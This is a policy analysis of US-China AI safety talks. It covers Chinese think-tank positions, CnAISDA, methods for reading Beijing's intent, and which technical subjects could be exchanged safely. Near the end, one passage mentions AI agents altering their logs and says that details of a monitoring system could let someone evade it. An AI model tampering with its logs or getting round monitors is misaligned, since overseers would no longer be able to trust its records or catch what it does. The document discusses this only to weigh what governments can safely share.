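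The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is also state-backed but has produced much less safety research. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He has since said that people should build stronger defenses instead of limiting AI's capabilities. Despite his public concern, his academy has not put many resources into such defenses, according to the same essay.

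Chinese technical research on frontier AI safety has grown. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the subject in the six months before May 2024, up from about six a month before that. Most of the leading research groups were at universities.

Chinese authors don't always mean the same thing by "loss of control". In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (CISS, 2025), researchers at Tsinghua found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese literature. They derived two meanings from ordinary usage: a machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. The first meaning would include a chatbot that gives wrong answers. When a policy essay warns of losing control without giving examples, the warning may therefore refer to something much less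 serious than self-replicating models.

### How much should the two countries attempt?

CICIR has the largest ambitions of these institutes. Foreign specialists generally regard it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. But its researchers were more conciliatory in an essay of 13 May, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, than the minister was in September. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, they warned that loss of control over AI could lead to nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. As evidence of AI's rapid progress, they cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

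CICIR proposes "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries, in AI as in other fields. Its researchers argue that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and influence to bring other countries to an effective system of governance. The White House used a very similar formula for the whole relationship four days later, so CICIR's researchers may have known what the leaders were going to agree. The formula covers more than AI, and it doesn't specify which tests negotiators should compare or which weapons they should limit.

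In May, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested starting with narrow subjects in which both countries clearly face the same risk. Her examples were technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises that simulate an AI emergency, agreement on terms, and a way to report incidents. She is particularly worried that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

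Xiao was also more direct than most about what Washington should change. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (CISS, 2026), a collection of essays published after the May summit, she writes that treating China purely as a rival may unite American politicians but leaves little room for cooperation on shared risks. By *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an article of September 2026, she had practical requests for both governments:

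- no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue
- a technical working group that meets regularly
- emergency contact points in the relevant agencies
- voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither side should carry out
- protection for researchers, who should not have to fear trouble with later travel because they took part in technical talks.

Three weeks later, the governments agreed on an incident channel similar to her idea of contact points. The US government did not follow her advice on timing when it tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting.

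Xiao also criticises Beijing. She points out that the Chinese government had not published a clear agenda or specific aims for the dialogue, and so had let the Americans propose many of the subjects. This is fairly blunt for a scholar whose centre does research for several ministries.

Her colleague Dong Ting's proposals are narrower still. She wants the two governments to give each other a few hours to check a suspicious video or other AI-generated material before reacting to it. She also wants each country's software to be able to read the other's labels on such content. Neither proposal requires either side to trust the other's AI models or reveal how its own work.

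Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, takes a position between Xiao's and CICIR's. He would add to the red lines on nuclear weapons that he proposed in May by extending the principle of human control to highly destructive conventional weapons. He admits that the countries would have trouble checking such promises. For civilian AI, he suggests a common way to grade cross-border risks and discusses unemployment, climate, public health and ethics. This is a long list for two governments that had not yet held their first meeting, but it would let them begin with whatever proves easiest.

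At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the National Institute for Global Strategy at CASS also called on the US and Chinese governments to revive their dialogue. They agreed to do so four months later.

### Whose red lines?

Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of Fudan's governance centre, set stricter conditions in an essay published on 14 May. She wants both countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and the results of attacks on their own models. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment or technology-review systems that Washington alone defines. She also wants cooperation limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command.

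Cai's own list includes red lines for nuclear command, where Sun wants them too. The disagreement is about who may write them, and Cai's condition would become important as soon as the talks turned from nuclear weapons to civilian models. For example, an American official might offer China the test methods that American agencies already use. Xiao would probably see this as a useful start for a technical working group, but Cai would want China to help design the tests.

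Cai also worries that governments will use AI safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled workers. Her concern resembles Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security. Some American restrictions have little to do with the risk of an AI accident, but a powerful open-weight model can help criminals, whichever country it comes from. Applied strictly, her condition would therefore exclude one of the harder safety problems.

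Cai's third condition puts her at odds with CICIR. CICIR's researchers stress that only China and the United States can lead, whereas Cai rejects a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries to take part. Sun also denies that cooperation should lead to joint rule by the two countries. Cai's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance makes the case at greater length in an undated report. It argues that export controls, technology alliances and diverging standards leave smaller countries with fewer choices. It wants China to help developing countries build their own computing infrastructure, language models and safety tests, and it rejects closed rules set by a few states.

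On this point Cai is closer than CICIR to the foreign ministry, which prefers the United Nations, while CICIR is closer to the general formula that the two presidents adopted for relations between their countries.

### Rivalry in Chinese writing

Other Chinese scholars expect competition to continue whatever the diplomats agree. Qi Haotian of Peking University, who wrote the essay on military AI in the CISS collection, says neither country will willingly give up ground in this field. He thinks their rivalry is worse than the usual security dilemma, in which states arm themselves out of fear of each other, because both countries also want to use the technology to change the situation in their favour. Chinese officials, by contrast, usually say China does not seek an AI arms race.

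Qi still sees a use for communication between the armed forces if its purpose is modest. He thinks a hotline should help officials find out whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, whether someone has disguised it, and whether it is still spreading. He would leave blame for later. The first message would follow an agreed form and give the time of the event, the sectors affected, the steps taken to contain it, and how confident the sender is about the cause. He also suggests that the two countries promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against each other, an old Chinese request that the United States has never accepted.

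In *超越二元论*, Qi (2025) proposes an explanation for why China and the United States compete in some areas and cooperate in others. He sorts AI relations into four kinds, based on how serious a risk is and how easily the parties can recognise it. The four are joint development, regulation to prevent harm, competitive confrontation and cautious separation. His cases include green industry, nuclear risk and the race to build large language models. The scheme implies that a single set of talks on "AI" would cover subjects on which the two governments have quite different relations. Qi also warns that countries judge the same risk differently, which makes one less willing than the other to cooperate or take precautions.

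Lu Chuanying of Tongji University treats artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and reason across many fields) mainly as a question of national development. He says the United States concentrates money and computing power on ever better models, while China spreads AI through industry and public services. He also says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of general intelligence. Lu associates the American path with greater disputes over safety, and the Chinese path with higher coordination costs and less certain breakthroughs. His contrast is useful but oversimplified, because several Chinese companies are also trying to build the most capable models they can.

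### Where did CnAISDA come from?

The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of a campaign by a small group of scientists and former officials. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, compared advanced AI to a new species at a Shanghai conference in 2024. He said humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council that AI could lead to human extinction. Xue Lan worked on ethical norms for the science ministry that asked developers to keep AI under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work on AI principles as early as 2019 and now heads CISS.

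When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of these experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Chinese speakers openly supported the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it should cover. Singer and colleagues describe what followed as a competition, in which groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes and put up websites where they claimed to represent China. Zeng had already announced his own safety network.

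CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event that Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute co-hosted on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its founders made it a network so that they didn't have to choose between the rivals. CCID also joined, which surprised Singer and colleagues, who suggest that it may be there to advocate for development.

CnAISDA has no publicly known director. Yao, Xue and Zeng are the most prominent experts involved, and its address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua. Fu introduced CnAISDA publicly in Paris and in a newspaper article, but its website doesn't mention her. In the same article, she disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing that they can be safer because outsiders can find their flaws, although she conceded that they may be easier to misuse.

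CnAISDA's official standing was just as unclear in mid-2025. Fu said the government had supported its creation but did not say which department. Singer and colleagues say it could have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and over 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. All this fits their conclusion that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad.

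The founding document is nonetheless ambitious. CnAISDA wants the international community to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating, and scientists to agree on red lines. In the English version, it calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity's existence. In the Chinese version, it calls for early warning but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference may only be loose translation, but a threshold would commit developers to much more, because someone would have to measure whether a model had crossed it.

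CnAISDA held an event at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, and its members have continued their unofficial talks with foreigners. In London in April 2026, Yao and other scientists warned that people with little technical skill could gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A month later, Bessent named a similar danger as the subject of the official talks.

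American officials would still find CnAISDA an awkward partner. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it. CAISI, the natural counterpart for an exchange on testing, is part of the Commerce Department.

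## How far can official intent be read from these reports?

Reports by Chinese institutes are good evidence of what Chinese experts are allowed to argue in public, but weak evidence of what Beijing would agree to. Reading many of them adds less than one might expect, because the writers follow the same speeches and often repeat one another. A single official act in which Beijing gives something up can be better evidence of whether China would accept limits on its AI companies.

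Since Mao's time, foreign specialists have had to judge Chinese policy from texts, which they rank by authority. More recently, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced how experts' ideas end up in Chinese AI regulations.

### Which sources speak for the leadership?

In *Valedictory*, an essay on how to study Chinese leaders, former CIA analyst Alice Miller traces the method to the Second World War, when American analysts read Nazi propaganda for clues to German policy. They assumed that a government that controls the media also controls their content, so a reader can infer a text's political purpose. Miller gives an example from China, where official media for years listed the country's "four modernizations" in a fixed order, with agriculture first. In February 1981, they put industry first. Nobody explained the change, but the order had been so consistent that the change was clearly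 deliberate.

Chinese leaders don't control every text so tightly. In *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012), Michael Swaine sorted sources into three groups.

| Group | What belongs to it | Whose view it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authoritative | Government and Party statements; foreign and defence ministry statements and briefings; editorials in People's Daily | The leadership's or a ministry's |
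| Quasi-authoritative | People's Daily articles under pen names such as "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of the centre" | An important official body's, indirectly |
| Non-authoritative | Signed articles, academic journals, most commentary by Xinhua, everything in Global Times | The author's or the outlet's |

Statements within the top group also differ in rank. A government or Party statement outranks a foreign ministry statement, which outranks an answer at the ministry's daily briefing. When Guo Jiakun cited TC260's new framework in reply to a reporter in September 2026, he spoke for China, but in one of the least authoritative forms.

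Swaine used the three groups to study how China reacted when the Obama administration turned its attention to Asia. He found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative comments, but about a hundred from other sources. The ministries were restrained and at times conciliatory, while many of the other writers accused the United States of trying to contain China. Simply counting articles would have made Beijing's official position look much harsher than it was. With AI, the same method could make Beijing look more cooperative than it is, because some institute scholars are more worried about the technology, and more eager to cooperate, than the ministries are.

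Journalists often mistake Global Times articles for official statements. After Trump's 2016 phone call with Taiwan's president, The Guardian ran a headline that "state media" wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) points out that the source was a Global Times editorial. Miller told Swaine that nothing in the newspaper is authoritative, because it is a commercial product that doesn't represent its owner, People's Daily. However, the ministry statements and summit accounts it reprints keep the authority of whoever issued them.

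The scheme fits AI policy imperfectly. Swaine designed it for comments on foreign affairs, so it has no obvious place for a technical standard. TC260's framework deserves more weight than an institute report because the Cyberspace Administration guides the committee, but it deserves less than a speech by Xi. Specialists have also often used the method to interpret threats, as Godwin and Miller do in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of how Beijing signals that it may retaliate. Beijing may signal offers to cooperate differently. However, Miller says analysts used the method to detect the signals that preceded the US-China opening around 1970, so it can also help identify friendlier intentions.

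Institute reports are in the bottom group. Miller is unsure whether specialists' articles reflect the Party line or are more like opinion pieces in American newspapers, without political importance until a leader takes them up. She also distinguishes China's internal publications, which circulate only among authorised readers and help officials reach decisions, from its public media, which explain those decisions afterwards. An institute's frankest advice on AI may therefore be in internal papers that foreigners don't see.

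### How do expert ideas become rules?

Sheehan sees the experts as having more influence. His *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how officials understand it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about solutions, and then the ministries write the rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

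Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two layers. Xi set a general direction but did not appear to shape individual regulations. The Cyberspace Administration drafted the rules, often with help from experts attached to other ministries. Sheehan names CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance as especially influential, so their reports deserve more attention than most.

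*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) follows two ideas through the funnel. In 2020, a magazine article based partly on research by Chinese sociologists described how delivery apps pushed couriers to work dangerously fast. The article caused a public outcry, and within about a year the government's rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers. In the other case, the technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name for deepfakes, and regulators adopted the term.

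Both cases show that people outside the government can change binding Chinese rules, though not how often they do. Sheehan works backwards from finished regulations, so he finds the ideas that succeeded but not the proposals that officials ignored. His cases are also domestic, and a regulator can add a clause about couriers without asking the Politburo. An agreement with Washington to limit frontier models would need the top leadership's approval.

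The politics has also changed since Sheehan wrote. He thought the debate was unusually open because AI policy was new and technical. In July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). Experts now have an official line on AI to follow, which may leave them less room to argue.

### Where do readers go wrong?

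Reports of Xi's speech at that conference emphasized different parts of it. Vaid's report led with Xi's statement that no single country should dominate the AI industry. The headline of the Associated Press report, Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026), was about global cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) began with innovation, openness and open source. All three reports are fair, but a reader who saw only one would have a poor idea of Xi's priorities.

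Chinese institutions also write with foreigners in mind. In 2011, testimony in FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* described how Chinese elites tailored messages to American audiences in ways that served Chinese interests, and recommended comparing those messages with what the same people tell audiences at home. A day after Xi spoke in Shanghai, Global Times sent *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) abroad through an American press-release service. The headline alone shows that it was promotion. Texts like CnAISDA's founding document, whose English version contains a stronger safety promise than the Chinese one, are harder to interpret.

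Xi told the conference that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good". Global Times repeated the phrase the next day, as did Fudan University's AI governance centre in its notice of an interview with its secretary-general. Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive* (2026) used it within a week. The shared phrase is evidence of one decision about wording, not of three institutions reaching the same conclusion.

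People also copy one another without any instruction from above. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined how Chinese websites covered an American scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. Several said the scenario was 76 pages long, though it has 71, so they were probably copying from a shared source. Many also left out the parts about China. The analysts could not tell whether nervous writers, editors or officials had made those cuts, so not every omission should be treated as government policy.

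Institutes also have their own interests. Chinese experts advance their careers by pitching ideas to the leadership, as Miller notes, much as think-tank researchers do in Washington. An institute that sells or runs AI tests, as CAICT does, stands to gain if regulators require more of them. Its advice may still be right, but doesn't by itself show that the ministry above it agrees. In an extreme case, Hu Xijin threatened Australia in 2021 while he was editor of Global Times. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) notes that other official outlets had not amplified his threats and judges them to be "entrepreneurial messaging", meaning that Hu acted on his own initiative.

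Translation can change the tone of a sentence. American advocates quote Ding Xuexiang as warning at Davos in 2025 of "reckless" competition between countries, using English taken from a video of the event. The official Chinese account in English uses "disorderly" instead. An American is likely to read "reckless" as criticism of a race to build dangerous AI, but "disorderly" could as easily refer to trade barriers or wasteful investment. Readers who don't know Chinese can compare English versions. For example, the newsletter Sinocism prints Xi's Shanghai speech in Chinese beside a machine translation that its editor has revised. Its title for the speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), differs slightly from the official English one.

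Finally, different parts of the Chinese state can take different positions at the same time. Within about a week in September 2026, the minister of state security presented American models as a threat, TC260 warned about self-improving AI, and He Lifeng went to New York to talk to Bessent. The security ministry, the standards committee and the trade negotiators have different jobs, and Sheehan describes Chinese ministries as competing for the leadership's approval. A reader who relies on any one of them could therefore be wrong about what China would do, even if they quote it accurately.

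### One memo in three versions

A list of quotations can contain several of these errors at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, published versions of such a list, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, in April, July and October 2026. MIRI says that the statements demonstrate a Chinese desire "to coordinate on the problem of AI". The title and this claim show that MIRI is open about having looked for encouraging statements.

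The April version came out before Xi's Shanghai speech. In July, MIRI put the speech at the top and introduced it by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". The quotation itself is about AI's "staggering speed" and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the 13 October version, MIRI kept the quotation but wrote only that Xi "warned".

The dropped claim was an inference, but it had some basis, since a leader who wants measures against loss of control presumably thinks it could happen. But Xi asked for precautions and did not describe AI escaping its makers' control, and "control" can also have political meanings in Chinese policy, as Rebecca Arcesati noted in DigiChina's forum on the speech. The October version is better because it lets readers judge Xi's words for themselves.

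However, neither version gives a fair idea of the whole speech. MIRI's quotation ends with Xi's wish to ensure "that AI is always under human control". In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he goes straight on to oppose an "overstretching" of national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. MIRI also leaves out his support for open-source AI and his offers to developing countries. An American official who had read only the memo would expect to discuss loss of control with his Chinese counterpart, but would be less prepared if the counterpart also raised chips and open-source models, and could cite the same page of the speech.

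The October version has 13 entries, which differ a great deal in authority.

| Source | Entries | What they can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi, Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang | 4 | The leadership's public line, plus one commitment on nuclear weapons |
| Foreign ministry and UN ambassador | 2 | China's diplomatic position |
| Declaration signed with other countries | 1 | A general promise to cooperate |
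| TC260 | 1 | What technical officials worry about |
| CnAISDA and its leading scientists | 1 | What a network that mainly faces abroad wants to project |
| Individual scientists and scholars | 4 | What prominent experts may say |

The most alarming statements are in the last group. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who features in four of the 13 entries, spoke of human extinction at the UN Security Council in 2023. The statements by Chinese leaders that MIRI collected contain nothing similar. When both appear in one list of signals from China, readers can easily attribute Zeng's fears to the government.

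Ambassador Zhang Jun also addressed the Security Council that July. He said that the world must ensure "risks beyond human control do not occur", and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". This was three years before Xi mentioned loss of control in Shanghai. Zhang's speech is probably the memo's most useful entry for outsiders trying to understand official policy, because an ambassador speaks for his government and Zhang named a specific ability that people should keep. He did not say who should be able to press the button or what would oblige them to press it.

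MIRI opens the memo by claiming that China has "consistently signaled" its willingness to engage since at least 2017, citing the AI development plan China published that year. According to Sheehan, the plan was mainly about promoting AI, with the aim of leading the world by 2030, and included a rough timetable for regulation. It is therefore weak evidence of an early offer to cooperate. The memo's later entries support the claim that China is willing to talk, but only the statement on nuclear weapons provides much evidence about whether China would accept limits.

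### What does a search leave out?

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by policymakers and leading experts in both countries. For the Chinese statements, they searched first for the term for artificial general intelligence, then for further terms they found in the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They concentrated on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are.

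The study correctly found that experts in both countries worry about intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control, but its search could hardly have produced a different result. A Chinese professor who considers such fears exaggerated, or an official who writes only about growth, would rarely have passed its filter. The study therefore shows that some prominent people in China have these concerns, but it can't show how common the concerns are among such people.

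Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 specification for generative AI services in which TC260 told companies to pay attention to models that can deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Their search terms would lead to such a sentence. But loss of control isn't among the 31 risks that companies have to test for under the same specification, and a researcher who counted requirements would have described the document as an instrument of censorship. Wasil and Durgin also quote some of the rules on censorship, which makes their account fairer than their search terms alone would have made it.

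The American half of the study offers a check on the method. It includes senators who wanted a policy for artificial general intelligence and others who warned that AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Someone in Beijing could have concluded from such statements in 2024 that Washington was about to regulate frontier AI, but two years later federal testing of these models is still voluntary. American readers know that a senator's warning does not mean a law will follow, and they should be at least as cautious about inferring policy from a professor's warning in China.

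The study and MIRI's memo share some evidence. Both draw on a website where Concordia AI compiles Chinese experts' views, and both quote Zeng's remark that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Treating the study's agreement as further support for the memo would therefore count Zeng's remark twice. Wasil and Durgin also describe their method as subjective and their findings as illustrative.

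### How much should ten friendly reports count?

A calculation shows why double counting is so misleading. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing would accept binding limits on frontier AI. A Chinese institute then publishes a report favouring cooperation. The reader thinks such a report would be 90 per cent likely if Beijing were willing, and 70 per cent likely if it were not, because institutes have many other reasons to write one.

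The report is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely in the first case as in the second. The starting probability of 20 per cent is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by this ratio gives about 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 24 per cent.

| Evidence | How much likelier if Beijing is willing | Probability of willingness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 20% |
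| One friendly report | 0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.3 times | 24% |
| Ten friendly reports, wrongly treated as independent | (0.90 ÷ 0.70)¹⁰ ≈ 12 times | 76% |
| One costly act | 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15 times | 79% |
| The same act, when Beijing might well have another motive | 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3 times | 43% |

Ten reports would justify an estimate of 76 per cent only if each institute had reached its view independently. If all ten repeat a phrase from the same speech, they provide little more evidence than one report would, and the estimate should stay close to 24 per cent. For real reports, the estimate will fall somewhere in between, and probably closer to 24 per cent when they all appear in the weeks after a summit.

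A government that didn't mean what it said would be unlikely to take a step that required it to give something up. Beijing could, for example, hold back a leading Chinese model until the model had passed a test for loss of control, or let foreign experts watch such a test. In the calculation, even a willing government has only a 30 per cent chance of taking such a step, but the step is still strong evidence of willingness because an unwilling government would almost never take it.

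The last row shows why motives matter. If Beijing restricted the release of open-weight models, Americans might welcome this as a safety measure, but it would also stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. An act that also serves another purpose is weaker evidence of intent, however much Beijing gives up by taking it.

If the same reader sees no act during the period that requires sacrifice, the probability that the government is willing to cooperate falls from 20 to about 15 per cent. The drop is modest because most willing governments wouldn't have acted by then.

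### How well would the method have worked in the past?

China's attempt at a general AI law is a good test of how far official intent can be read from such reports. In June 2023, the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft for the legislature. Two months later, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a detailed model law. Chinese scholars expected a comprehensive law that would build on the existing regulations. Sheehan, a well-informed foreign observer, also wrote that China would probably issue a law in the years ahead.

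China still has no such law three years after the model law appeared, and the State Council dropped the draft from its plan in 2025. Sheehan gave no date, so he may still turn out to be right, but so far the model law has not been a preview of binding rules.

Ranking the sources would have helped readers only partly. They would have discounted the scholars' text, but they would also have trusted the State Council, which is about as authoritative as a Chinese source can be. The other two questions would have helped more. The pieces of evidence weren't fully independent, since Sheehan based his forecast partly on the State Council's plan and the scholars published their model law after it. And nobody had given anything up, because a government can easily drop an item from a legislative plan.

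Experts' writing was a better guide to China's 2023 rules on generative AI than the official draft was. The Cyberspace Administration's April draft required training data and chatbots' answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft unusually openly, and the final version was much less restrictive. Readers who relied only on the draft because it was official would have overestimated how strict China was going to be, even though the debate gave reason to expect looser rules.

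This supports the main reply to sceptics, which is that institute reports show the limits of permitted debate and sometimes come before policy. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist quoted by The China Project, says unofficial commentary in the Chinese media also offers insight into "the bounds of acceptable policy debate", and that when censors delete an article, outsiders learn that its author went too far. By this measure, Beijing evidently still allows debate on the subject, since Chinese scholars can write openly about AI beyond human control and even criticise their own government for coming to the dialogue without a clear agenda.

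Recent events partly support the second half of the reply. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle ten months before Xi used the phrase about AI, so people who read the committee's documents learned of this concern earlier than those who waited for his speech. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed emergency contact points in an article three weeks before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Her proposal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Americans had also proposed an alert system, and she may have known what the negotiators were discussing. But a foreign official who had read her article would at least have known that the idea was acceptable in Beijing.

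The reply is therefore right about which subjects China might discuss and what wording it might accept, but it is much less persuasive about binding limits. The expert ideas that became policy in these cases were protections for workers, a technical term, a softer rule and possibly a hotline. None of them required China to hold back its most capable AI while a rival kept developing its own.

### A checklist for a new report

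1. Who issued the text, and does it commit that body or only the author?
2. Is there a Chinese version for readers at home, and does it differ from the English one?
3. Which phrases come from an earlier speech by a leader? What remains without them is the institute's own contribution.
4. What would the institute gain if officials followed its advice?
5. What comes directly before and after the passage that people are quoting?
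6. Have more powerful Chinese bodies taken a different position?
7. Would the institute probably have published the same text if Beijing had no intention of accepting limits?
8. Has any part of the government since done something costly that fits the report, and could it have had another motive?

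## Which subjects could the two sides work on, and through which bodies?

The United States and China could exchange definitions, incident reports and general methods for testing AI models without giving away much. The results of cyber tests and the details of nuclear command systems are far more sensitive. Finding people to carry out the exchange may be harder than finding subjects. In both countries, the officials with authority over AI mostly lack the expertise to judge a frontier model, and the experts can't make commitments for their governments.

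### How have researchers chosen subjects?

The most systematic search for common ground is a study published in two versions. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., January 2025) gives recommendations for diplomats. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., May 2025) describes the method and results. The same eight researchers wrote both from the same analysis, so they count as one piece of evidence.

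The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages on the risks of AI and ways of governing it. Two of the researchers separately graded how far the countries agree on each subject, then discussed the grades that differed.

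| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
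| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The researchers want the two governments to discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from non-state actors, even though they graded agreement there as only moderate. They argue that both countries emphasize testing and fear the theft of model weights, and that unofficial talks suggest the governments could agree on what to test for. They would leave reliability and adversarial testing to standards bodies, the labelling of AI-generated content to industry groups, and newer ideas to Track 2 talks.

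This seems sensible because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two governments can agree on a subject without it being worth discussing. For instance, both want reliable products, but neither needs the other's help to get them.

China and the United States are both concerned about AI and chemical weapons, but they test for different things. CAICT's safety tests put hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help a weapon maker beyond what the internet already offers. A chatbot that refuses to name a poison does well on CAICT's kind of test, but measuring how much a model helps requires an experiment in which people try to make progress with and without it.

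The study's age is a bigger weakness. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from executive branch documents, especially Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Nearly half of the 241 Chinese passages come from companies. The study is therefore a better guide to what the two countries' AI communities thought in early 2024 than to what either government thinks today. Since then, TC260 has written much more about loss of control, while Washington has concentrated on cyber capabilities.

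### What would an exchange give away?

Two governments may be unable to discuss a danger safely even if both care about it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks to check for in any joint work on safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more, or expose other national secrets. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

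They conclude that researching verification and writing shared protocols are less risky than running joint evaluations or sharing computing infrastructure. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, whereas a good evaluation can teach the other side something new. These conclusions rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and Siddiqui was a lead author here too, so the paper is not an independent check on his other study.

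Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release falls on the border between the two categories. Advice on when to test, who should do it and how to report the results is a protocol. The tests themselves are evaluations, and some use tricks to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which evaluators found useful for discovering what a model could do and developers later built into their products. Developers could also adopt a trick that makes a model better at hacking.

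The two sides could still share their methods of testing models for dangers without sharing what they find. They could compare ways to check whether a model saw the test questions during training, and ways to measure how often a test gives the same result when repeated. They could also run tests with the same software, such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute has published.

Neither government wants AI to help terrorists make biological weapons. But sharing test questions about making a pathogen would partly reveal how to make one, and sharing the answers would reveal more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends several measures that would reveal less. Governments could agree on a limit to how much help a model may give, or on filters that keep weapons knowledge out of training data. They could also screen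 orders for synthetic DNA, which would reveal nothing about either country's AI.

Cyber misuse is more difficult because each government suspects the other of attacking it. A list of flaws that a model has found in widely used software would help both countries repair their systems, but the country that shares the list also gives up flaws it could have used in an attack. An assessment of what AI could do to a country's power grid would show an enemy where the grid is weak. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University nevertheless considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao suggests that the two countries identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect, which they could do without disclosing any flaws. They could also exchange what they know about criminals' methods.

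The danger of losing control of AI is less familiar, but much of the useful knowledge about it is less secret. For example, a report that agents altered their logs is of little use for building a better model. Details of the monitoring system that caught the agents are more sensitive, because someone could use those details to evade it. Some safety methods also make models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues think it would be safer for governments to compare ways of testing the systems that monitor and restrain a model than ways of testing the model itself.

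Nuclear command is the most secret of these subjects, yet the two countries have already agreed, in Lima, that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this because the promise reveals nothing about their AI systems. Officials could go further by describing which decisions need a person's confirmation. But if they explained where AI helps to process early warnings, they might show the other side how to deceive the system.

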